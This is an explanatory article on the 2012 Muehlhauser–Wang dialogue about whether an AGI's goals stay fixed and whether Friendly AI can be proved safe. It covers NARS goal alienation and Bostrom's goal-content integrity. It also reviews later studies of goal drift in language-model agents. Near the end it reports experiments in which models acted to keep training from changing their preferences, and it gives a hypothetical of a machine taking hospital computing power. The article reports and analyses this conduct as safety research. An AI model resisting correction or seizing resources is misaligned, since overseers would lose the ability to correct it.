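# The 2012 Muehlhauser–Wang dialogue on fixed goals and provable Friendly AI

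## What was the dialogue, and what did each man mean by intelligence?

The *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* is a written debate about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle nearly every kind of problem. Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang exchanged eight letters between 7 and 20 April 2012, and Muehlhauser published them on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. Muehlhauser wanted researchers to work out how to make AGI safe before anyone built it. Wang thought it was impossible to do this first, and suspected that Muehlhauser had the wrong kind of machine in mind.

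Muehlhauser directed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had long argued for "Friendly AI", a programme for designing an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it improves itself. Muehlhauser wrote papers for the institute and spoke for its views but did not build AI systems.

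Wang taught computer science at Temple University in Philadelphia, edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, and had worked for two decades on the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1995 doctoral dissertation on the system. NARS is a general reasoner that learns from experience and can revise any of its beliefs. Each belief has a frequency and a confidence. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. Confidence grows with the amount of evidence, and in the usual setting *w* pieces of evidence give a confidence of *w*/(*w* + 1). If the system has met ten swans and nine were white, its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always change the belief.

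The letters were part of the *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (2012), which had two other guests. Ben Goertzel, chairman of the AGI company Novamente and co-editor with Wang of several books, began his exchange in January with the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was interviewed in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). The *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) opened on April 11, so Muehlhauser was writing to all three men at once for part of that month.

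### The letters of April 2012

Muehlhauser started from six statements that he and Goertzel had already agreed on:

1. Death that nobody chooses is bad, and the right technology could prevent it.
2. People can enhance themselves by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course, because its technologies can destroy it, people are often stupid, and a voluntary halt to technical progress is unlikely.
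4. AGI will probably arrive this century.
5. AGI will transform the world, and could threaten humanity's existence or turn out to be the best thing that ever happened to it.
6. A good outcome will take careful effort.

Wang had told Muehlhauser privately that he agreed, depending on what "AGI" meant. The last three statements, half of the common ground, are all about AGI, so Wang's agreement to them depended on how the term was defined. Soon afterwards, on 8 April, Muehlhauser put a reworded version of the list to Hibbard and reported that Goertzel and Wang had both agreed to it, without mentioning Wang's condition.

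*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon, recommended speeding up research on AI safety and slowing down research on AI capabilities, so that the first superhuman AGI is a safe one. Muehlhauser wanted to discuss this recommendation, and Wang rejected it in his first reply for four reasons. First, he said it rested on a speculative notion of intelligence that most AGI researchers do not share, and he thought nobody would ever build an AGI of that kind. Second, he argued that only actual AI research could show which sort of AGI is possible, and that banning research because of imaginary risks would do as much damage as risky research. Third, he held that if intelligence is adaptive, a friendly AI will come mainly from proper education, and design alone cannot make one safe. Fourth, he said Yudkowsky's approach had serious conceptual problems,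 which the AGI community had not bothered to criticise.

Both men wrote again on 10 April, mostly about definitions. Wang summarized his position on 12 April, and a week later Muehlhauser replied with an argument that advanced systems will protect their final goals. On 20 April Wang declined to continue, writing that both sides had made their beliefs clear and that trying to convert each other would be a poor use of their time, so readers could now judge for themselves.

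### Wang: adaptation under scarcity

Wang defines intelligence as "the ability to adapt to the environment under insufficient knowledge and resources". He calls this condition the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). In his view, an AGI is a computer system that follows roughly the same principles as the human mind. It need not behave like a person, because behaviour also depends on a system's body, initial motives and experience, which in a machine may be nothing like ours.

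AIKR requires more than finite resources, which every computer has. According to Wang's course notes, *Objective and Path*, an intelligent system must also work in real time, stay open to tasks it did not expect, and learn from experience. Most software does none of this, and Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives everyday examples. When a disk is full, the user has to decide what to delete. An algorithm that needs three seconds usually gives no result after two, and no better result if the user waits longer than three. Most programs also reject information that conflicts with what they already hold. Such a program has *limited* resources, but they are *sufficient* for the only goals it attempts. Insufficiency in Wang's sense is therefore a relation between a system and its problems, and no amount of hardware removes it as long as harder problems keep arriving.

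Computer scientists have remedies for particular shortages. Some programs forget old data to free memory, some logics withdraw a conclusion when new evidence arrives, and "anytime" algorithms keep improving an answer until interrupted. Wang objects that each remedy addresses one shortage and assumes the others don't exist. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), one of two papers he referred Muehlhauser to, he argued that minor revisions of the traditional models of rationality would not be enough and that a theory has to assume scarcity from the start. Muehlhauser admired the paper.

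Wang accepts that, under his definition, solving a problem takes only computation rather than intelligence once somebody has reduced it to an algorithm that existing computers can run. AI researchers have long complained that the public stops calling a problem "AI" as soon as a program solves it, and Wang thinks the public is partly right. A chess program could beat every human and show no intelligence in his sense, while a clumsy system that was learning chess alongside everything else might show a good deal.

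The second paper Wang recommended, *What Do You Mean by "AI"?* (2008), sorts definitions of AI into five types, by whether they aim to reproduce the mind's structure, behaviour, capabilities, functions or principles. He considered all five aims legitimate but thought they led research in very different directions. His own definition of intelligence is of the principles type, and so, in a way, is the one he argued against throughout the dialogue.

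### Muehlhauser: getting results

Muehlhauser and Salamon had defined intelligence as an agent's capacity to efficiently use resources, such as money or computing power, to shape the world according to its preferences. Under this definition, an AGI is a system that matches or exceeds humans in that capacity in virtually every domain of interest, regardless of how it does so. Muehlhauser offered "instrumental rationality" as a substitute for "intelligence" to keep the argument from becoming a dispute over words.

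Muehlhauser restated the idea a year later in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), building on a definition by the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They had surveyed existing definitions and found that they converged on the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is evidence against Wang's claim that Muehlhauser's notion was a minority view, although neither Wang nor Muehlhauser gave a count of AGI researchers. Muehlhauser added efficiency to Legg and Hutter's definition, making intelligence roughly optimisation power divided by the resources used. He admitted that this was imprecise but thought it did no harm, since engineers had made decades of progress on self-driving cars without precisely defining the term. A footnote includes Wang's 2008 definition among several that Muehlhauser said had their own merits.

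Wang wanted more from a definition, and in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he set four requirements: it should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible. His own definition draws a sharp boundary but fits common usage less well, because most people would call a machine intelligent if it solved every problem it was given, however easily.

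### Why Wang says AIXI is not intelligent

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is a mathematical counterpart of that imaginary machine. It receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. It starts with every computable environment it might be in. It then narrows these to the ones compatible with the data it has seen so far, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* explains. Each remaining environment is in effect a computer program, and shorter programs count for more. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI uses these weights to calculate the expected reward of each possible course of action, takes the first step of the best one, and recalculates when the next observation arrives.

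No computer could run AIXI, because the list of programs it considers is infinite and no general method can determine which of them will ever finish. AIXI is a theoretical ideal, and its admirers hoped to rank practical systems by how closely they approach it.

No agent can score higher than AIXI on the measure that Legg and Hutter built from their definition. But AIXI is not intelligent at all by Wang's definition, because it has unlimited time and memory. It also starts with every hypothesis it could ever need, whereas NARS has only those it has had time to form.

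Legg and Hutter had considered adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence and called the idea either superfluous or wrong, citing Wang's definition as an example of the latter. They argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would think it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

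Neither example is a strong objection to Wang's definition. He judges whether resources are insufficient relative to the problems a system faces, so a vastly more powerful computer would still qualify as intelligent if it had to adapt to problems beyond its means. Only unlimited resources would disqualify it. He also doesn't rank minds by how few resources they use. The rat is a bigger problem for Muehlhauser, whose 2013 formula divides by resources used and so seems to rank the rat above the human. The formula also gives AIXI a score of zero, since any finite achievement divided by unlimited resources is zero. Scarcity mattered to both men, but Muehlhauser counted resource use against performance, while Wang thought scarcity was what made intelligence necessary.

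### Do conclusions about AIXI apply to NARS?

Wang brought up AIXI on 10 April, though Muehlhauser's first two letters had not mentioned it. He presumably had in mind the paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, which, according to Hibbard, discusses AIXI as an important milestone towards AI. Wang wrote that AIXI and NARS are fundamentally different and that NARS does not approximate AIXI, so most of what Muehlhauser had to say about AIXI was hardly relevant to NARS or to most other AGI projects. In Wang's view, a notion of AGI broad enough to cover both would be too broad to support any interesting conclusion. *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the premise behind this argument, which is that a system with limited resources does not necessarily come to resemble one with unlimited resources as its resources grow.

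Muehlhauser replied that his notion of intelligence included Wang's as a special case. He and Salamon had required only that a system use resources efficiently to achieve goals, and he said that systems like AIXI and systems that obey AIKR could both do this "if implemented/approximated successfully".

This answers the complaint that he had defined Wang's kind of machine out of the discussion. It does not show that his conclusions hold for that machine, because systems that meet the same definition can still differ in other ways. A conclusion carries over from AIXI to NARS only if the argument for it relies solely on features the two share, so each conclusion has to be checked separately.

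Some conclusions fail the check, and on these Wang's instinct was sound. The proofs that AIXI is optimal require unlimited computing power. In the same month, Muehlhauser told Hibbard that nobody could build a Friendly AI from a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to maximise rewards it receives from outside. AIXI is such a system and NARS is not, so his claim doesn't apply to NARS. AIXI is also a doubtful model of the self-improving machines that worried Muehlhauser's institute. A later LessWrong piece, *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXI cannot understand how improving itself would change its future actions.

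The conclusion that mattered most to Muehlhauser was that a very broad range of agents, including agents under AIKR, would develop "convergent instrumental goals", meaning that whatever they ultimately wanted, they would want some of the same means to it, such as more resources. The argument requires an agent that has goals and pursues them competently, but not one with infinite computing power. If anything, scarcity strengthens the argument, because a system that is always short of time and memory has a standing reason to want more of both. AIKR alone therefore does not rebut it. Wang also needs his claim that an adaptive system's goals themselves change with experience. At the time, Wang could only guess at the case against him, because he had been unable to get hold of the paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on which Muehlhauser relied.

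Muehlhauser also questioned Wang's remark that "that kind of 'AGI' will never be built". This is a startling prediction if AGI just means a system that equals or outperforms people at achieving goals of all kinds. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang really meant it, and whether humans were very close to a natural ceiling on that ability. Wang didn't answer in his next letter. AIKR doesn't imply a ceiling anywhere near the human level, because a machine can have too few resources for its problems and still have far more than a brain. Wang probably meant only that nobody would build an AGI like AIXI, which is easy to accept. But if he meant only that, his first objection is much weaker, because Muehlhauser was worried about any machine that outperforms people, whatever principles it runs on.

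### Readers' reactions, and the two men since

LessWrong was Muehlhauser's own community, but some readers there thought Wang was the better writer. One self-described layman found Wang's points intuitively clear but kept getting lost in Muehlhauser's jargon. Another attributed the clarity to wording that invites readers to picture an AI as a person, but was careful not to accuse Wang himself of anthropomorphism. A third reader thought the dialogue reflected a "huge rift" between LessWrong's view of AGI and more mainstream views. This reader said it was obvious to researchers who copy the brain's algorithms that an AGI would start out like a child.

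Muehlhauser's links annoyed people more than his arguments did. He had linked everyday phrases such as "wrong question" to LessWrong posts, and one commenter called this "a bit squicky, alienating and potentially condescending" towards a professor of computer science. Others defended the links, saying the letters were for the public as well as for Wang.

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he went on to lead its funding of AI governance work. In the spring of 2026, Wang was still teaching at Temple and developing NARS and the theory behind it. He published a second edition of *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, his account of the system's reasoning, in 2025 and a book in Chinese, *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*, in 2026.

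## Do the goals of an intelligent system stay fixed?

Wang told Muehlhauser that the goals an adaptive system actively pursues keep changing with its experience, and that its initial goals do not fully restrict them. Muehlhauser agreed about goals that a system adopts as a means to something else, but he expected any advanced AGI to protect the goals it ultimately serves. Wang based his claim on how NARS turns one goal into another.

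### How NARS handles a goal

A goal in NARS is a statement that the system tries to make true. A designer or user supplies the original goals, and the system produces derived goals from them. Each goal has a *desire-value*, which measures the evidence that the system wants the statement to be true. The desire-value, like a belief, has a frequency and a confidence. Each goal also has a *priority*, which determines how much processing time it currently gets. Priority depends on how urgent, achievable and relevant the goal is, and it fades with time. When storage runs short, the system deletes whatever has the lowest priority.

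Wang, in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), a paper for that year's AGI conference, described what happens when the system works on a goal:

1. It checks whether the goal is already met.
2. If not, it looks for an operation that would meet the goal directly.
3. If there is none, it uses a belief to propose a means. If it wants A and believes that B leads to A, then B becomes a candidate goal.
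4. It adjusts the desire-value of B, which combines the support and opposition from all the goals it has considered so far.
5. If that desire-value is high enough, and the system believes it can achieve B, it adopts B as a goal and pursues it alongside A.

The fourth step is for safety. Wang explains in *The self-organization of goals*, the section of his online book that he recommended to Muehlhauser, that without this step the system might rush into an action that ruins a more important goal. When two goals conflict, the one with the higher desire-value takes priority.

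As an invented example, suppose a user gives an office robot the goal of keeping visitors happy, with a desire-value of frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. The robot has served coffee to ten visitors, and nine were happy. Like the earlier belief about swans, its belief that coffee leads to happy visitors has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. The robot has no single operation that makes visitors happy, so it considers serving coffee as a derived goal.

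Wang's books don't specify exactly how to calculate the new desire-value. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, recommends the formula that NARS already uses for deduction. The new frequency is the product of the two old frequencies, and the new confidence is that product multiplied by both old confidences. This gives serving coffee a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.74. Suppose this is enough for the robot to adopt the goal.

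Ten more visitors then get coffee, and none of them is happy. The belief now has nine favourable cases out of 20.

| Visitors served | Belief that coffee works: frequency | Belief: confidence | Desire-value if derived now: frequency | Desire-value: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The robot now believes, with more confidence than before, that coffee works less than half the time. If it were considering coffee for the first time, it might well reject it. But it already has the goal, and NARS does not automatically withdraw a goal when the belief behind it no longer supports it. The robot keeps serving coffee until it revises or forgets the goal.

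### When a means becomes an end

Wang calls this "goal alienation". A derived goal becomes independent of the goal it came from and may work against it, as it would if the robot kept visitors waiting while it made coffee. He took the idea from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described the "functional autonomy" of human motives, in which people start doing something as a means to an end and later do it for its own sake. Wang extended this to all intelligent systems.

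Wang gives three reasons why limited knowledge and resources make alienation unavoidable. First, remembering where every goal came from and checking that record each time would be very inefficient, if it were possible at all. Second, a derived goal may be worth keeping after the goal it came from is gone, because other goals may need it now or later. Third, a system that doesn't know enough has no sure way to tell whether a derived goal is still worth pursuing. A designer could allow only derived goals that provably agree with the original ones, but Wang thinks the result would be a conventional computer with no intelligence.

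When a LessWrong post titled *Pei Wang* linked to the conference paper in October 2012, one reader asked whether Wang thought inconsistent subgoals were unavoidable or desirable. His book suggests he thought they were a bit of both. Alienation makes a system harder to control, but Wang also thinks it produces the human motives that differ most from those of other animals, including the enjoyment of art, music and games. He adds that many of the highest achievers in science, sport and business love the activity itself more than the money or fame it brings.

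Wang's reasons show that a limited system cannot keep rechecking all its derived goals, but not that it cannot recheck the important ones. The robot can check now and then whether it still believes that coffee makes visitors happy, even if it has no record of why it started serving coffee. A system with little time would sensibly save such checks for the goals that use the most resources or could do the most damage, which are also the ones that matter most for safety. Wang's claim that alienation is inevitable is therefore convincing for minor goals but much less convincing for major ones.

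A check can still give the wrong answer, because the system's beliefs may be false. But if the system chooses a bad means out of ignorance, its ultimate goals need not have changed.

### Why an agent would protect its final goals

Muehlhauser's reply of 19 April quoted an argument from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom distinguishes final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it achieve something else. An agent whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi might be able to reprogram itself to count grains of sand instead. It has to judge that change by its current goal, and it would calculate fewer digits of pi if it counted sand, so it has a reason to refuse. The same reasoning works for almost any final goal, and Bostrom calls the resulting aim "goal-content integrity". He says it doesn't apply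 to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns.

Goal-content integrity is one of the convergent instrumental goals that Muehlhauser had warned about. Bostrom's other examples are survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), published in a volume that Wang co-edited. Omohundro called such aims "drives", meaning tendencies present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He thought almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the formulas they use to score possible outcomes, though he discussed exceptions. Muehlhauser told Goertzel on 11 April that he preferred Bostrom's version of the argument.

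Bostrom allowed four exceptions of his own:

- **Social signalling.** An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it.
- **Social preferences.** Other agents may care what its goals are, and it may want to please or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
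- **Storage costs.** If part of a utility function is expensive to store or process, and is unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent has a reason to delete it.

The last exception comes close to Wang's point, since in both cases an agent with limited resources gives up some control over its goals to save memory or time. But Bostrom's agent weighs the tradeoff and discards something that will probably never matter. NARS doesn't maintain the link between a derived goal and its parent, so it can lose the link without any such decision, even when the parent matters a great deal.

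This exposes a gap in Muehlhauser's reply. Bostrom's argument shows that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, but the agent also has to notice a change coming and be able to stop it. The agent in the pi example faces an obvious choice, whereas alienation would happen gradually, as a side effect of ordinary work, and each step might look harmless. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be better at recognising their instrumental reasons, and he wrote mainly about superintelligence, so his argument supports much weaker conclusions about a system of roughly human ability. He also notes that people often let their own values drift. For example, someone who decides to have a child may not care much for children yet, but may correctly predict that they will come to love their own child for its own sake.

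### Wang's answer on self-protection and resources

By the time of his conference paper, Wang could cite the Bostrom article he had been unable to get in April. He conceded that an AGI would very probably develop goals of protecting itself and acquiring resources, and listed them among the lasting goals that are "clearly desirable or inevitable". But he called this half of the story, because a system can seek resources without putting them above everything else. Everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if nothing else counted. Wang's remedy, for people and machines alike, is to keep such a goal from becoming dominant rather than to stop it from forming.

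Wang also doubted that these goals would converge regardless of a system's experience. He argued that an AGI might have more computing power and experience than any human, but it would never know everything or be able to do everything, so it could not achieve all its goals.

That last argument doesn't refute Bostrom's claim, which was only that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these means across a wide range of goals and situations. An agent can want more resources without being all-powerful. Bostrom also accepted that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks the technology to expand using few resources, or if it has equally strong competitors.

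Wang's point about dominance is better, but his own theory creates a problem for it. If derived goals can become independent, so can the goal of acquiring resources. A system might start gathering money or computing power for a harmless purpose and continue after that purpose no longer applied. Wang relied on competing goals to keep any one goal from dominating, and in NARS they often would. But he gave no reason to think they always would, and experience could strengthen the dangerous goal as easily as the others.

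The paper doesn't discuss goal-content integrity, the part of Bostrom's argument that Muehlhauser had actually quoted.

### Where the disagreement lies

In Bostrom's terms, Wang was claiming that an intelligent system acquires new final goals through experience, without anyone choosing them. Muehlhauser seems to have understood him to mean only that instrumental goals change, which nobody disputed. Their different vocabularies hid the stronger claim. Wang classifies goals as original or derived, according to where they came from, while Bostrom classifies them as final or instrumental, according to what they are for. A derived goal that becomes an end in itself is still derived in Wang's terms, but it has become final in Bostrom's.

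In Wang's view, a system's original goals can persist while losing influence, because a system with limited resources acts on only a few of its goals at a time, and the original ones may not be among them. NARS can also forget an original goal, since every goal's priority fades, whatever its source. Muehlhauser predicted that whatever a powerful AGI did next would serve its final goals. A system that kept its original goal in memory but seldom acted on it would not support that prediction.

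The two men therefore disagreed about whether an advanced system would regularly check its derived goals against its final ones. If it does, it drops derived goals that no longer serve the final ones, and Muehlhauser's prediction holds. If it doesn't, its behaviour depends more and more on its history. According to Bostrom's argument, a system has a reason to make these checks, and greater computing power makes them easier. Wang could answer that a more powerful system would also take on harder problems and have more goals to check.

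A further difficulty for Muehlhauser is that there may be no single goal to check against. Wang thought a general system would always have several separate goals that could conflict. They can all be described as one combined goal, as a physicist adds up several forces, but Wang thought this was a poor way to design or analyse a system because the combination keeps changing. Bostrom's argument can still apply to such a system, since each goal gives the system a reason to keep that goal. But the argument doesn't give the system a reason to preserve the balance between its goals.

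Neither Muehlhauser nor Wang expected an AGI to become good simply by becoming more intelligent. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Wang likewise called intelligence "morally neutral" and said that a designer could start a system with any goals.

### Goal drift in language models

Researchers have since used language models to test how well an artificial agent keeps to a goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the two goals required different stocks. The model then received emails and news stories that favoured the other goal, but none ordered it to switch. The researchers measured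 how much less of its budget the model spent on stocks that suited its assigned goal than it did in a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2, and the maximum was 1.

All four models drifted from their assigned goals. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Each test used 20 random variations. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other significantly reduced the drift.

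Another of their tests comes closer to goal alienation. The models had to seek profits for a while so that they could cut emissions later, and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases across 240 runs, and only slight drift in failing to sell the stocks it already held. The models' original goal stayed in their instructions throughout, so they had not lost it in the way Wang described. Arike and colleagues considered their follow-up tests only suggestive evidence that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour.

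Newer models drift less, but not in every situation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In the hardest test, most models correctly identified the goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. This suggests that a system can identify its goal and still fail to correct everything that conflicts with it. Drift was weaker when the researchers replaced the fund with a simulated hospital emergency room.

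It is not always clear which goal a model is drifting from. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in sequence, with an instruction to favour one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The code contained comments in favour of the other value. They ran each version ten times. When told to put efficiency first, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth task, but it rarely drifted when told to put security first. The researchers concluded that models more readily abandon instructions that conflict with values they hold strongly, although Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. In Wang's terms, the instruction and the trained value are both original goals, since people supplied both. GPT-5 mini's behaviour could therefore count as drift from its instructions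 or as adherence to its training.

Some evidence also supports Muehlhauser's side. In a few experiments, models have acted to keep training from changing their preferences. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies, rated the evidence for strategic deception, which includes this behaviour, as only "weakly plausible". This was partly because the models may have been following patterns suggested by artificial prompts.

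None of these experiments directly tests the kind of system Wang had in mind. The drift studies lasted for a single run and used models whose training was already over, so what the models picked up during the run was text in their context. NARS revises its beliefs for as long as it runs and accumulates lasting derived goals, which is where alienation is supposed to happen. The experiments on preserving preferences concern changes that trainers impose, whereas alienation comes from a system's own reasoning. A direct test would follow a continually learning system for a long time and count how many of its derived goals persisted after they stopped being useful.

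### Goals and anti-goals in NARS

Researchers working on NARS are still settling more basic questions about its goals. Xu, a researcher at Temple who developed the idea in discussions with Wang, pointed out in July 2026 that the system's logic had no clear way to represent avoiding something. Programmers usually wrote "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not being hurt", which could lead the system to act in ways that cause injury. Suppose that pressing a button is followed by no injury 90% of the time, but that pressing it while a light is on leads to injury 70% of the time. The system adopts pressing as a goal because it is usually followed by no injury. It may then press even when the light is on, because the 90% belief supports pressing more strongly than the 70% belief counts against it.

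Xu's solution is to add a separate category of "anti-goals", events that the system tries to avoid. If pressing a button leads to injury and injury is an anti-goal, then pressing the button becomes an anti-goal too, and the system doesn't press it. The system no longer treats the usual absence of injury after an action as a reason to perform it. It acts to prevent an injury only if it has evidence that the injury happens without the action and doesn't happen with it. Xu tested the new rules in four small simulations of 160 steps each. The system correctly pressed a button to get food or prevent injury, and left it alone when pressing would cause injury or prevent food from arriving.

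Anti-goals would give designers a more precise way to express a prohibition, such as one against hurting people, but they would not make it permanent. Xu writes that a system's motivations can weaken or change with new experience, and leaves the question of how the system acquires them to future work.

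## Could an AI be proved friendly?

Wang also made an argument that would hold even if advanced systems do protect their final goals. On 10 April 2012 he wrote that nobody can guarantee the safety or friendliness of an AI that works with insufficient knowledge and resources. In his view, people would first have to agree on the AI's goals, and even with good goals it could still make bad mistakes.

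### Wang's three objections

Wang was responding to *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm. He disagreed with what he took to be its central proposal, which was that designers should give an AI the same goals as people before it becomes too capable to control. Muehlhauser and Wang's letters contain three objections to it:

1. An adaptive system's derived goals do not follow logically from its original ones. Designers could fully control its goals only by controlling everything it experiences, which is practically impossible.
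2. Even if designers could make the goals match a specification exactly, somebody has to write the specification, and people rarely agree on anything, let alone a question this big.
3. Even if people agreed on the goals and could enforce them, the system could still do damage in a new situation through ignorance.

Each objection assumes, for the sake of argument, that the one before it has been answered. Any one of them would be enough for Wang to defeat a guarantee, so Muehlhauser would have to answer all three.

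Wang also argued more generally that an AI can't be proved safe. Proofs establish theorems, which follow from the axioms of a formal system. Whether an AI will be safe is an empirical question about what happens in the world, so evidence can strongly support an answer but can't prove it. This is true even if the AI is built on logic or probability theory.

Wang told another interviewer that making a superhuman AI provably friendly was like making an aeroplane provably safe or a baby provably ethical. He respected the motive but thought nobody could define the goal accurately. He asked what would have happened if someone had told the Wright brothers to prove their aeroplane safe before building it.

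The aeroplane comparison helps Wang less than it seems to, because engineers can prove particular facts about flight software even though nobody can prove that an aeroplane will never crash. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), published on Omohundro's website, made this case for AI and pointed out that safety-critical industries already used such proofs successfully.

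### Muehlhauser's answers

Muehlhauser gave two of his answers on 8 April, before Wang had spelled out these objections. In the first, he agreed that Yudkowsky's approach had serious conceptual problems, that Friendly AI might be incoherent, and that it looked impossible at the time. But he argued that hard problems often look impossible until someone has a key insight, and that Friendly AI might be the only way to secure a good future. This is a reason to keep working despite Wang's objections, but it doesn't answer any of them. It also depends on there being no better alternative, and Wang believed that education was one.

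Muehlhauser's other early answer was that designers need not write down a finished list of values. The AI could learn human values and then "extrapolate" them, working out what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) had illustrated the appeal of this idea by pointing out that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that the AI could instead be instructed, for example, to do what we would have told it to do if we knew everything it knows. Muehlhauser and Helm also thought human values were too complex to specify directly, and recommended theories that define value by what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

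Extrapolation partly meets the objection that people don't agree, because some disagreements rest on factual mistakes and would end with better information. But designers would still have to decide whose values to include, how to weigh them, and what counts as an improved version of a person. People could disagree about these choices too, and might still disagree about values however much they knew. On 19 April Muehlhauser himself listed finding out what humans want as an open problem.

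In the same letter, Muehlhauser answered the objection about changing goals by arguing that advanced systems would protect their final goals. He accepted that exact prediction is impossible because, as Wang pointed out, behaviour also depends on knowledge and resources. But he said that we can still predict what a capable system will aim at if we know its final goals. For example, a superintelligent machine that ultimately wanted nothing except to finish the video game Super Mario Bros in half an hour would very probably do so. Yudkowsky had earlier used the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He could predict where they would end up without being able to predict any of the turns.

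The Super Mario example partly answers the objection about ignorance. A system that knows more makes fewer mistakes, so if it cares about people it will harm them by accident less often. But it could still harm them, and Wang was arguing only against a guarantee that it never would.

The example also shows why a predictable system may not be safe. A machine whose only goal was to finish the game might take computing power from a hospital to do it. Muehlhauser meant the example partly as a warning, since he then said that we don't know how to tell a superintelligent machine to do what we want.

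### Three things a proof could show

Neither man said exactly what a proof of friendliness would prove. There are at least three possibilities:

- A **code proof** shows that a program meets a written specification. For example, it might show that a sorting program always returns its list in the right order.
- A **goal-stability proof** shows that a system that rewrites its own code will keep the same goals.
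- An **outcome proof** shows that running the system will turn out well for people.

Wang's point about theorems is decisive against an outcome proof, because such a proof has to start from a description of the world, and we can check that description only by observation. The point has much less force against a code proof, because a program is a mathematical object. We would still need empirical evidence that the computer runs the program as designed and that the specification captures what its author wanted.

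A proof that an AI's goals will stay the same is feasible in principle if the goals are an explicit part of its code, such as a formula for scoring outcomes. It would be far harder for NARS, whose goals depend on its experience, because the proof would have to cover every experience the system might have.

Yudkowsky mainly sought goal stability, which he discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, an essay published in 2008. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) responded to the claim that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its code to remove any constraint. He replied, as Bostrom later did, that an AI able to change its goals would not necessarily want to, just as he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. The remaining danger was that the AI would change its goals by mistake.

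Yudkowsky modeled his approach to avoiding mistakes on how engineers check a computer chip with 155 million transistors. An engineer chooses the intermediate steps of a proof, a complex program fills in the details, and a simple program verifies every step. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might do all of this itself whenever it changed its own code. He called this "one way" an AI might remain knowably stable in its goals, but did not work it out in detail.

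Proof appealed to him because a self-improving AI might rewrite itself so many times. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined a million changes in a row, none of which could be allowed to have catastrophic effects. Suppose each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance that the goals survive all of them is then

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

A formal proof doesn't accumulate risk with each step. If its axioms are consistent and the checker works, a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as one with ten. But if the designers defined the goals wrongly, the AI would preserve the error through a million changes to itself. Yudkowsky called this kind of error "philosophical failure", meaning successfully building the wrong thing.

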